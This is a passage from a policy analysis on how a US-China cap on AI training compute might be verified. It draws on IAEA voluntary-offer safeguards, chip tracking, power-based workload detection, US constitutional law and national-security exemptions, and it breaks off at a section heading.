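A government that accepted the cap would want to know whether American and Chinese developers were obeying it. The NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear-weapon states let the IAEA into some of their civilian facilities. They do so under *voluntary-offer agreements*, in which each state lists the facilities that the agency may inspect. The United States or China could offer to open data centres in the same way, without waiting for a treaty on AI.

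The nuclear offers were a response to a complaint about discrimination, and they are old enough to show how well they answered it.

### Johnson's offer

In the late 1960s, West Germany and Japan had growing nuclear industries. The draft NPT would send inspectors into their plants but not those of their American and British competitors. Industrialised states without nuclear weapons expected this to cost their companies money, according to *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, a 1988 review by von Baeckmann, an adviser to the agency's head of safeguards. They also feared that inspectors would learn trade secrets and details of confidential contracts.

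The IAEA's rules at the time, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), already required the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. But that requirement did not address the cost of inspections or the fact that some competitors were not inspected.

President Lyndon Johnson responded on 2 December 1967, in a speech on the 25th anniversary of the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance" once safeguards applied under the treaty. President Carter's *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement on Nuclear Safeguards* (1978) quotes Johnson's assurance that the offer included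 private companies, such as utilities with power reactors and the makers of their fuel. Britain made a similar offer two days after Johnson.

The agreements took much longer. Britain's took effect in 1978 and the American one in December 1980, ten years after the NPT did. France followed in 1981, although it had not yet joined the treaty, then the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989. Von Baeckmann explains that Britain signed once several major industrial states had accepted inspections and it was time to keep the promise. The states without nuclear weapons therefore accepted inspections first, as they had gone first on disarmament.

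Von Baeckmann has no doubt that the offers helped persuade some countries to accept safeguards, and cites a declaration West Germany made when it signed the NPT. He was defending his own agency's work, but he is probably right. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before any of the five agreements was in force, so if the offers influenced them, they did so while they were still only promises.

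### How the agreements work

The state gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the agency selects some of them. A selected facility must provide design information, keep accounts of its nuclear material and let inspectors check them, much as a facility in a non-nuclear-weapon state such as Brazil would.

The main difference is that inspectors in Brazil check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, while inspectors in a nuclear-weapon state check that nobody has withdrawn material from safeguards except as the agreement allows. The agreement lets the state withdraw material at any time, after notifying the IAEA. However, where a voluntary-offer agreement replaces inspections the state had accepted under an earlier deal, the state must keep at least an equivalent amount of material under safeguards.

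An additional protocol can give inspectors access beyond the listed facilities. The IAEA adopted a model protocol in 1997, after Iraq and North Korea had run secret weapons programmes. Iraq had evaded inspectors because they visited only the sites it declared. According to the Arms Control Association, the model protocol lets inspectors visit any location, declared or not, to resolve a question about a state's declarations.

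All five nuclear-weapon states have signed protocols, but the terms differ widely. The American protocol gives inspectors much the same access as they have in states without nuclear weapons, apart from a national-security exclusion, and the United States was the first of the five to host a visit under its protocol. The French and British protocols allow less access, and the Chinese and Russian ones don't provide for such visits.

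| State | First agreement in force | What the state offers for inspection | Access beyond listed facilities | Facilities under safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | All facilities except those with direct national security significance | Broad, with a national-security exclusion | 1 storage facility |
| United Kingdom | 1978 | All facilities, with a similar exclusion | Limited | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities |
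| France | 1981 | Material that France designates | Limited | 1 fuel plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant |
| Russia | 1985 | Some power stations and research reactors | None | 1 storage facility |
| China | 1989 | Facilities that China chooses | None | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant |

### Why the IAEA inspects so few facilities

The five nuclear-weapon states had a total of ten facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024, according to figures from Hiroshima Prefecture (2026). *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (Hiroshima for Global Peace, 2024) gives the same figures for 2022. The total has barely grown since 1986, when the agency inspected nine facilities and China had no agreement. The five states have more than half of the world's power reactors, but only one, in China, was under IAEA safeguards in 2024. Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, had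 as many facilities under safeguards as all five combined.

The five nuclear-weapon states offer far more facilities than the IAEA selects. France had 17 open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, according to Hiroshima Prefecture, and the agency chose three. Its inspectors made ten visits totaling 61 working days. The United States and Britain list all their civilian facilities. Since 1977 the American list has included more than 200 facilities licensed by the country's nuclear regulator.

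The main reason is money. From the start, people discussing the offers thought full inspection would be too expensive, and they suggested that the IAEA do between a fifth and a third of the work that full inspection would require. Von Baeckmann reports that the IAEA never reached even that level. In 1986 its inspectors spent about 900 days in the nuclear-weapon states and about 7,400 in the rest of the world.

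Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) gives some estimates of what wider inspections would require. Soon after 1993, the IAEA calculated that covering every civilian activity in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. In 1996, an American laboratory estimated that inspecting all the nuclear material at about 875 locations in those states plus India, Israel and Pakistan would take 35,000 inspector-days a year, when the agency was using 8,200 for all its existing work.

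The IAEA would also get little for the money. A nuclear-weapon state already has bombs and may legally make more, so showing that one of its power stations hasn't supplied material for them makes hardly any difference. Under Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency until 2009, it added facilities in these states only if there was a specific benefit or somebody else paid. The United States, for example, paid the agency to verify the dilution of highly enriched uranium. Russia had supplied China with an enrichment plant on condition that the IAEA inspect it.

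The IAEA's priorities haven't changed much. It has revised how it plans inspections, but its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts off deciding whether to apply the new method to the five nuclear-weapon states until the agency has dealt with states that have comprehensive safeguards agreements.

### What the inspectors can conclude

The IAEA can establish much less about the five nuclear-weapon states than about many other states. In its annual conclusions for 2024, it found that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states, a conclusion it draws only after also looking for signs of undeclared work. For the five, it concluded only that material under safeguards in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow.

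The second conclusion would be true even if one of the five were doubling its arsenal. The state leaves its weapons plants off the list of sites open to inspection, inspectors in China and Russia have no right to visit unlisted sites, and any of the five can withdraw material from an inspected facility after giving notice. This does not breach the agreements, which were not designed to detect weapons work. Von Baeckmann concedes that inspections in these states do not directly contribute to non-proliferation.

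But he expected them to become more important if the five ever agreed to limit or reduce their weapons. Arms Control Wonk makes a similar point about a treaty banning the production of material for bombs. Under such a treaty, inspectors would have a violation to look for, and access to every civilian facility would be valuable because it could show that nobody was diverting material to the military.

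A symmetric cap is like such a ban in that the United States and China would both have promised not to exceed a limit, and inspectors would check whether they complied. Partial, voluntary inspection is adequate when the inspected state has given up nothing, but it would be much less adequate under a cap.

### The complaint today

After joining the NPT, states without nuclear weapons kept asking for more inspections of the five nuclear-weapon states. In 2010 all the treaty's members called, in a paragraph known as Action 30, for wider safeguards in those five states "in the most economic and practical way possible". Action 30 also says that comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should become universal once nuclear weapons have been completely eliminated. The five could therefore agree to it without accepting anything new in the meantime.

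The Non-Aligned Movement demanded comprehensive safeguards on the five nuclear-weapon states in 2023 and again in 2025. In 2025, Indonesia also objected to protocols that exempt any nuclear material or facilities. Brazil quoted Action 30 to support its view that signing an additional protocol is a sovereign choice. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that countries friendlier to the United States have also called for more safeguards in the five states, to make the system less discriminatory.

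So the offers answered the original complaint better than the later one. West German companies wanted to be sure that inspections wouldn't put them at a disadvantage, and a promise from Washington partly reassured them. The Non-Aligned states want the same legal duty for everyone, which no voluntary offer can give them.

According to Arms Control Wonk, most states without nuclear weapons care far more about disarmament than about equal inspections, and more inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states are unlikely to win much support for other treaties. Many developing countries also have little nuclear material to inspect and don't want a bigger safeguards budget. Russia, one of the five, has resisted, warning that the IAEA might extend its authority into states without comprehensive agreements. With little money or enthusiasm behind it, the demand for equal inspections has had almost no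 effect on the number of facilities inspected.

### Which data centres a government would offer

Suppose an American president copied Johnson and offered inspectors access to every data centre in the country except those with direct national security significance. The government could easily list the sites that host company websites or run chatbots for the public. It would probably leave out the intelligence agencies' clusters.

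The largest training clusters would be the hardest to classify as civilian or security sites. One cluster can train a model for office work and, months later, a model for finding flaws in enemy software, and may use much the same methods for both. A nuclear power station is easier to tell from a bomb factory, even if material can move between them. A government that thought its security depended on leading in AI could reasonably classify such a cluster as a security site. The exclusion would then cover the places where a breach of the cap was most likely. China might prefer the Soviet approach and offer only a few sites by name.

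Even with an honest list, inspectors could conclude little. Suppose the United States has 100 large data centres and lists 90, and inspectors choose three to visit. With good enough records, they could establish that nobody had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP in those three, but they would know nothing about the other 97. One large unlisted site would be enough to break the cap within hours.

The right to withdraw facilities would do even more damage than in the nuclear case. If a government takes plutonium out of an inspected store, inspectors can at least see that some is missing, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as before it. A government could remove a data centre from the list, train a model there and return the data centre to the list days later. To detect this, inspectors would need reliable records from the period when they had no right to be there.

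### Inspecting a few sites at random

Inspections can be effective even if they cover only a few sites at a time. Suppose inspectors choose 10 of 100 data centres at random each month, and a visit always reveals any forbidden training at that site during the month. A data centre that cheated every month would have a 90% chance of escaping detection in any one month, but its chance of escaping for a whole year would be 0.9^12, or about 28%. Inspectors would therefore have about a 72% chance of catching it within the year, with a tenth of the visits it would take to inspect every site each month.

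This works only if every data centre is on the list, because an unlisted one has no chance of a visit. It also works badly against a developer who needs just one run, since cheating for a single month carries only a 10% risk. Inspectors would have to rely on records or equipment that kept working between visits.

In nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA has mainly chosen facilities that earlier agreements already obliged it to inspect, and others where inspectors could learn something or where the plant competed internationally. This non-random selection was sensible for the agency's purposes, but it wouldn't do much to deter cheating.

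### What a voluntary offer is good for

A voluntary offer of inspection could still do some good before a treaty existed. The owner of a data centre in Kuala Lumpur who has to admit inspectors might worry that customers will move to an American competitor to keep their data private. West German companies had much the same worry. Inspections at the competitor's American sites would help, but only if inspectors actually went there. Most American nuclear companies have been eligible for inspection for decades without the IAEA selecting them, so their burden has been far lighter than their formal obligations suggest. Inspectors of data centres could concentrate on the companies that sell computing power abroad.

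Voluntary offers are also useful for training inspectors and testing methods, because the most advanced facilities are often in the most powerful countries. At a British enrichment plant, the IAEA developed a yes-or-no test for highly enriched uranium in the pipes. An AI inspectorate would need similar methods to determine whether a training run had exceeded the cap without exposing the model or the data. It would struggle to learn how to inspect a cluster of 100,000 chips if it had visited only small clusters in countries such as Brazil.

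The American and Chinese governments might also become less nervous about inspectors after working with them. Von Baeckmann thinks the voluntary offers improved the five nuclear-weapon states' understanding of safeguards and made it easier to introduce international verification in those states. This is plausible, although the number of facilities under inspection has barely changed since he wrote.

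Successful visits would not prove that a country was obeying the cap. If inspectors found nothing wrong at three American data centres, China would have good reason to trust their methods but might still not drop its plans for a larger model.

### What a compulsory version needs

Unlike the voluntary offers, the treaty banning nuclear weapons requires inspections of any nuclear-armed state that gives up its weapons and then joins. These inspections must give credible assurance about the country "as a whole", including that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the state must start negotiating the inspection agreement within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. No such state has joined, so the process is untested.

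An AI treaty would need the same standard. Governments would have to declare every cluster above a fixed size, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires, and inspectors would choose which ones to visit. Inspectors would also need a right to visit undeclared sites where they suspected a cluster, because a government that meant to cheat would be unlikely to declare the cluster it planned to use. A government could close a data centre, but it would have to account for the chips afterwards and could not withdraw the building from inspection simply by giving notice.

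The treaty would also need reliable funding, or its inspectors could end up visiting as few American sites as the IAEA does. Arms Control Wonk suggests that the IAEA might divide its future costs according to how much there is to inspect in each state. Members of an AI treaty could pay a yearly fee for each chip. At the 2025 price of an H100, the world's AI computing capacity would be worth about $530 billion, so a yearly fee of 0.1% would raise about $530 million. The United States would pay most of it because it has most of the chips. Even if newer chips have halved the value of that capacity, the fee would raise $265 million. For comparison, people in Vienna guessed in 2013 that inspecting a ban on producing bomb material might cost over $300 million a year.

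Nobody knows what inspecting data centres would cost, but the fee would be small compared with the price of the chips. It would also reduce a problem raised by some members of the IAEA's board, who think the agency's reliance on voluntary contributions from a few rich states could compromise its independence.

If the United States and China started with voluntary offers of inspection, they would need to agree at the outset on the date when inspection became compulsory. Action 30 of the 2010 Non-Proliferation Treaty action plan doesn't give such a date, so the five nuclear-weapon states can put off comprehensive safeguards for as long as they keep their arsenals.

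## Checking a cap where private firms own the largest clusters

Inspectors with compulsory powers would spend most of their time on private property. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In an older Epoch AI dataset, now retired, companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. An American president who accepted a cap would therefore be making a promise about machines that the US government doesn't own, and the owners could go to court to keep inspectors out. China's leaders could order companies to admit inspectors, but they could also order those companies to lie to them.

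### Counting chips and finding their owners

AI chips are easiest to check at the factory, because so few factories make them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. Governments could record each new chip's serial number, owner and site in a register, and compare the number of chips made with the number declared. If a plant made a million chips and owners declared 990,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 10,000. Ansari rates such a register as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no new science.

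Chips that already exist are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch AI could not identify. It has located sites holding only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Governments should do better because they can demand records, but even 10,000 missing H100s would be enough to reach the cap within days.

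Resale makes the records less reliable. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, alleging that they had misled Dell and Supermicro about where the servers were going. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping manifests and the records of the data centres that received the chips, because it concludes that nobody could feasibly follow every chip through all its distributors and resellers.

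A small sample can be enough to detect diverted chips. Suppose a company has diverted 1% of a million chips, and the records always show when a chip has been diverted. Auditors who trace 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted chip. If the company has diverted only 0.1%, their chance falls to 26%, and those 1,000 chips could still reach the cap in 23 days. The auditors would then have to trace 3,000 chips for a 95% chance. That is manageable, but forged records would defeat the audit unless someone also inspected the chips in person.

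New chips could help prove where they are. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of this check, with several dozen servers around the world, would cost less than $1 million over several years. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that chips stop working if they cannot prove their location, since a cheat could otherwise switch the feature off. This would not address older chips that lack the feature.

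### Establishing what the chips are doing

At a declared data centre, inspectors can check serial numbers against the register and look for signs that someone has moved or altered the equipment. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready now, though it takes many people and leaves gaps between visits. Inspectors can't tell from counting and examining the chips whether they are training a model or only running one.

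Power measurements can help distinguish training from inference, because the two draw power in different patterns. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training from inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

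Errors in the remaining 3% of cases could make most of the alarms false. Suppose 100 chips out of 10,000 are training, and the test is wrong 3% of the time in either direction. It will flag 97 of the chips that are training and 297 of those that aren't, so three-quarters of the alarms will be false. Repeated measurements would remove many of these errors, but not if some harmless work consistently looks like training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested this with simulated power readings. Five kinds of work that involved no training each registered as training at least 97% of the time.

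The opposite mistake is more dangerous, and the 97% figure comes from recordings in which nobody was trying to hide anything. A power reading is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a cluster, but it does not reliably establish what the cluster was doing.

Inspectors could get better evidence by repeating part of a training run. A developer would save copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training. Inspectors would then choose one of these intervals at random, rerun it on a computer both sides trusted, and check that it produced the next saved copy. This could confirm that a declared run was genuine without a full rerun. Ansari says the method still needs research, partly because nobody has shown that a developer couldn't invent a convincing record.

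It also can't reveal a run that the developer left out. To find one, inspectors need to account for all the computing at the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that the two sides can watch one point instead of thousands of chips. Because this is only a proposal, a treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on people at the site.

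### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden clusters would be the first part of the system to fail as the compute needed for a violation fell. Satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the world has about 500 data centres of that size, few enough to check one by one.

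A much smaller site could still reach the cap. The same paper puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, a one-megawatt site could hold about 770 of them and reach the cap in a month. A cluster of 16, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared, needs about 21 kilowatts, less than many public car chargers draw.

Electricity records, spies and whistleblowers could reveal some of the sites that satellites miss, but smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk. A developer might also split a training run across several sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this can work for the largest models.

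If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began. A cluster that escaped the first search could stay hidden for years, so the early months are important. Even a site too small for a large training run could do harm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on monitored chips can't stop someone from developing better training methods in a secret data centre.

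### Six layers of verification

None of these methods is good enough alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined how governments might combine them in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, they concluded that states could eventually check large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways, which they call layers.

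| Layer | What inspectors would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Existing features are probably hackable; replacing 4 million H100s could cost $120 billion |
| Taps on the network between chips | A sample of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated runs | An estimate of the total computing | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
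| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may say nothing |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information gathered without the other side's cooperation | Third countries can't easily check it |

A full layer would have to confirm that declared work was genuine and within the rules, rule out undeclared work at known sites, and find hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues stress that a system is only as good as the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, anyone planning to cheat would do better to build a hidden cluster.

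The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. A large project has many potential whistleblowers, since American developers often credit hundreds of people for a single model, but Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people who know about a project. They also expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

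The six layers are also not fully independent. If they were, and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But a small team that keeps its secret could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and much of the intelligence work at once. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, a violation would escape about 6% of the time.

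A bigger difficulty is that Baker and colleagues set out to detect thousands of chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed would do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, eight times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Even if all six layers worked as hoped, they might miss a run that broke the cap by less.

The same percentage error would also leave more computing unaccounted for in the countries with the most chips. Suppose sensors can account for a site's computing to within 5%. The unaccounted-for 5% would take about 15 months to reach the cap at a Brazilian site with 1,000 H100s, but less than five days at an American site with 100,000. Inspectors would need much more precise measurements in the United States and China than in Brazil to offer the same assurance.

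### How long the hardware would take

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related methods into four groups: ready now, near-term, needing research, and speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and physical inspections are ready now. On-chip meters that count FLOP, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still need research. The methods a treaty needs most are mainly in this third group.

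Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began in early 2027, the meters would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and early 2035. The second stage could be quicker if chip sales kept growing as fast as they have, because new chips would soon outnumber old ones. But a treaty that limited chip production would keep the old ones in use for longer.

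The H100 already has counters that record its arithmetic, but engineers built them for debugging, and a chip's owner might be able to tamper with them. Ansari argues that governance hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors could find, as with the seals the IAEA uses. Even a powerful state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time without leaving such traces.

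A state could more easily build a weakness into the design, which matters a great deal when one party supplies the other's chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. China would hardly accept an American company's meter as proof of American compliance, or want it inside Chinese data centres. Separate sensors, which both governments could take apart and examine, would be easier to agree on, though less precise.

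### Why better algorithms make the cap harder to police

As training methods improve, a fixed cap loosens about threefold each year. In time, dangerous systems might need so little training that they would also fall below the threshold for approval, and inspectors would not learn of them. If governments lower the cap to prevent this, inspectors have to find smaller clusters.

Better chips make the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the computing a chip can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. Suppose training a dangerous system within three months takes a 100-megawatt site today. If both trends continued, it would take a 21-megawatt site next year and a four-megawatt site the year after. In about 18 months, the site would drop below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably find. If nobody could get better chips, this would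 take a little over two years.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly and lower it whenever a new model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute. This would keep the threshold up to date, but it wouldn't make small clusters easier to find. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system can prevent violations indefinitely, but they think verification could give governments time to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread.

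### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and a treaty can't override it. It protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to admit a federal safety inspector without a warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with him. But the court added that inspectors could get a warrant without suspecting a business of a violation, as long as they had chosen it under a neutral plan. A plan that picks data centres at random should qualify.

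Inspectors can visit a few closely regulated businesses without a warrant. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Congress could strictly regulate large data centres and argue that these centres belonged on the list, but making a treaty depend on winning that argument would be unwise.

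Under the Fifth Amendment, the government would have to pay for any chips it seized. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, not counting the building. A limit on how owners use their chips is much less likely to require compensation, because courts seldom award it for a rule that only makes property less valuable. A permanent right of entry is more likely to require it than a limit on use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers regular access to their land. However, the court treated reasonable inspections required as a condition of a licence differently. Congress could therefore require a licence for large clusters and make inspection a condition of it.

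Trade secrets can also count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe a pesticide company compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. An AI company could lose far more if an inspector copied its model. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on a jointly guarded computer that outputs little more than a pass or fail result. Inspectors would not need to take the model away, though the developer would still have to trust the guards.

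The United States has faced most of these problems with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers many privately owned plants. Congress opened those plants to foreign inspectors with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, a routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, which officials can get without evidence of wrongdoing, and a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The Act also protects confidential business information and lets companies seek compensation from the US government if an international inspector takes their property.

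This would work well for routine visits to data centres but less well for urgent suspicions. If China suspected a secret training run in Texas because of an intercepted phone call, it might not want to reveal the call to an American judge, and without that evidence the judge might refuse the warrant.

The Act was also late. Inspections of private American plants began only in May 2000, three years after the convention took effect, and by then inspectors had been visiting plants in other countries for years. A similar delay would be far more serious under a compute cap, because a large American cluster could break the cap in hours. Congress should therefore have to pass the necessary law before the treaty takes effect.

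### What state control changes in China

The Chinese government could probably open private data centres to inspectors faster than Congress could. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to start. The Communist Party has committees inside many private companies, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist with intelligence work.

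But a government with so much control can also hide a violation. If China's leaders wanted a secret training run, no Chinese regulator or court would be independent enough to expose it. Local officials might also protect a favoured company without telling Beijing. In the 2010s some local governments in northern China under-reported pollution and interfered with air monitors, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors.

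A treaty can work without independent national regulators if foreign inspectors can check compliance directly. The IAEA and the OPCW both inspect sites in China, although the Chinese agencies they deal with answer to the government. Inspectors would count chips and measure their power use the same way in Shanghai as in Texas.

Methods that depend on people would work much less equally in the United States and China. An American engineer who discovered a secret run could talk to a journalist or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector might face an espionage charge. Baker and colleagues propose giving employees regular private contact with inspectors, which would help, but employees would have to trust their government not to punish them afterwards. Because the methods that depend on people are closest to being ready, an early treaty would probably expose more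 about American companies than Chinese ones.

### Clusters abroad

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. Malaysia controls the site and would have to declare it. But the rental records may be in Seattle and the engineers running the model in Beijing, so Malaysian inspectors could count the chips without finding out what they were used for.

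Each government would hold part of the evidence. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Malaysia has no comparable power over a headquarters in Seattle. It would be answerable for the site but would depend on the United States or the company to explain what happened there.

Cloud companies could be required to check their customers' identities, which Ansari considers achievable soon. The checks would need to cover several providers at once, because a developer could divide one run between data centres in Malaysia and Brazil. If each did 8 × 10²³ FLOP, both would appear within the cap although the whole run was well above it. The treaty's register should record who is using each cluster as well as where it is, so that inspectors can add up the parts of a run.

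Deciding whom to blame can also be hard. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud companies and host governments responsible for reporting violations. If Malaysia reported the Chinese developer, Malaysia would probably be innocent. If it failed to report a violation it should have noticed, other members could reasonably suspect it of helping.

### Would only the Americans comply?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that any such treaty would bind only one side. They say American companies would more or less obey because American courts enforce treaties, while China's leaders would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They add that a country that ignores an agreement can use it to learn about its rival's technology, and they compare the situation to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations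 during the Cold War.

They have a point about disclosure, since lawsuits, journalists and congressional hearings reveal much about American companies and China has nothing equivalent. But their argument is strongest against a treaty that relies on each country to police itself. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China won't trust each other, and would have each verify the other's compliance independently. If an American inspector found 5,000 undeclared chips in a Chinese data centre, the United States wouldn't need a Chinese court to confirm the finding.

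National technical means don't require trust either. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Soviet officials denied the violation for years, but admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. But the Soviet Union also ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned them. That treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned the programme's huge scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Satellites are more likely to find a 100-megawatt data centre, as they found the radar, than a few racks of chips in an ordinary building, which could stay hidden as the weapons laboratories did.

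Dodge and Hochberg also claim that inspection is nearly impossible because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing emails. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote that part of the article.) This would be a strong objection to a ban on particular uses of AI, but a training cap applies regardless of how the model is used. Their example of Versailles also gives their claim little support. By their own account, other countries knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would have made little difference.

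Brazil would be less able to check the cap than the United States or China, because it has no comparable satellites or intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that such countries could rely on the United States to expose Chinese violations and on China to expose American ones. That seems reasonable while the two are rivals, but it would fail if both broke the cap and agreed to overlook each other's violations.

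## Exemptions for military and intelligence computing

Governments usually keep foreigners out of military and intelligence sites, so inspectors could rarely check them. If a compute cap exempted those sites, companies in the United States, China and Brazil would all face the same limit, but the American and Chinese armed forces could go on training larger models. Such exemptions are common in arms control, and governments have written them into the first laws and treaties on AI.

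### Exemptions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a broad exemption, Article 2(3), which excludes any AI system sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies no matter who does the work, so a private company that builds a targeting system for the French army is as exempt as the army.

The word "exclusively" keeps systems with both military and civilian purposes under the law. But *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, such as ordinary policing, which the law does cover. It also argues that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law.

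The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has a looser AI convention (2024). Under Article 3(2), a member need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A general-purpose model that both the Pentagon and millions of civilians use is arguably "related to" national security, even though it does not serve that purpose exclusively. Exempt activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but each government decides for itself which activities qualify. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption, and SecurityWeek comments that in tense times a government can describe almost anything as national security. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether.

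Both exemptions have a lot to do with the organisations that wrote them, so they don't necessarily show that no government will sign an AI treaty covering its armed forces. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, as EU Monitor notes. Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's statute keeps that organisation out of national defence. The AI Act and the convention also largely leave out research on unreleased systems, so neither is mainly about training. One of the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, describes international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, which is an argument for dealing with it in a treaty.

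### Exemptions in arms control

The additional protocol between the United States and the IAEA keeps inspectors away from activities with direct national security significance and from related places and information. The United States decides what qualifies. Under the standard protocol, a country such as Japan may restrict what inspectors see at a sensitive site, but it can't cite national security to keep them out altogether.

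The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't let a member refuse an inspection on security grounds. But the 1998 US law that implements it lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection could threaten national security. There is no public record of a president using this power, but American officials would still have trouble objecting if Russia passed the same law.

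The NPT allows states without nuclear weapons to take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a naval reactor, because their safeguards cover peaceful nuclear activities and powering a submarine is a military activity that doesn't involve a bomb. The state must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and tell the agency how much uranium it is using, but the IAEA can't demand secret details about the submarine. Safeguards resume when the uranium returns to peaceful use.

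All of these states are allowed to use the naval exemption, but few are able to, and it is of no use to Nigeria. Brazil, which is developing its own nuclear-powered submarine, has opened talks with the IAEA about an arrangement for using the exemption. So has Australia, which expects to get its submarines with American and British help.

### How few chips an exempt site would need

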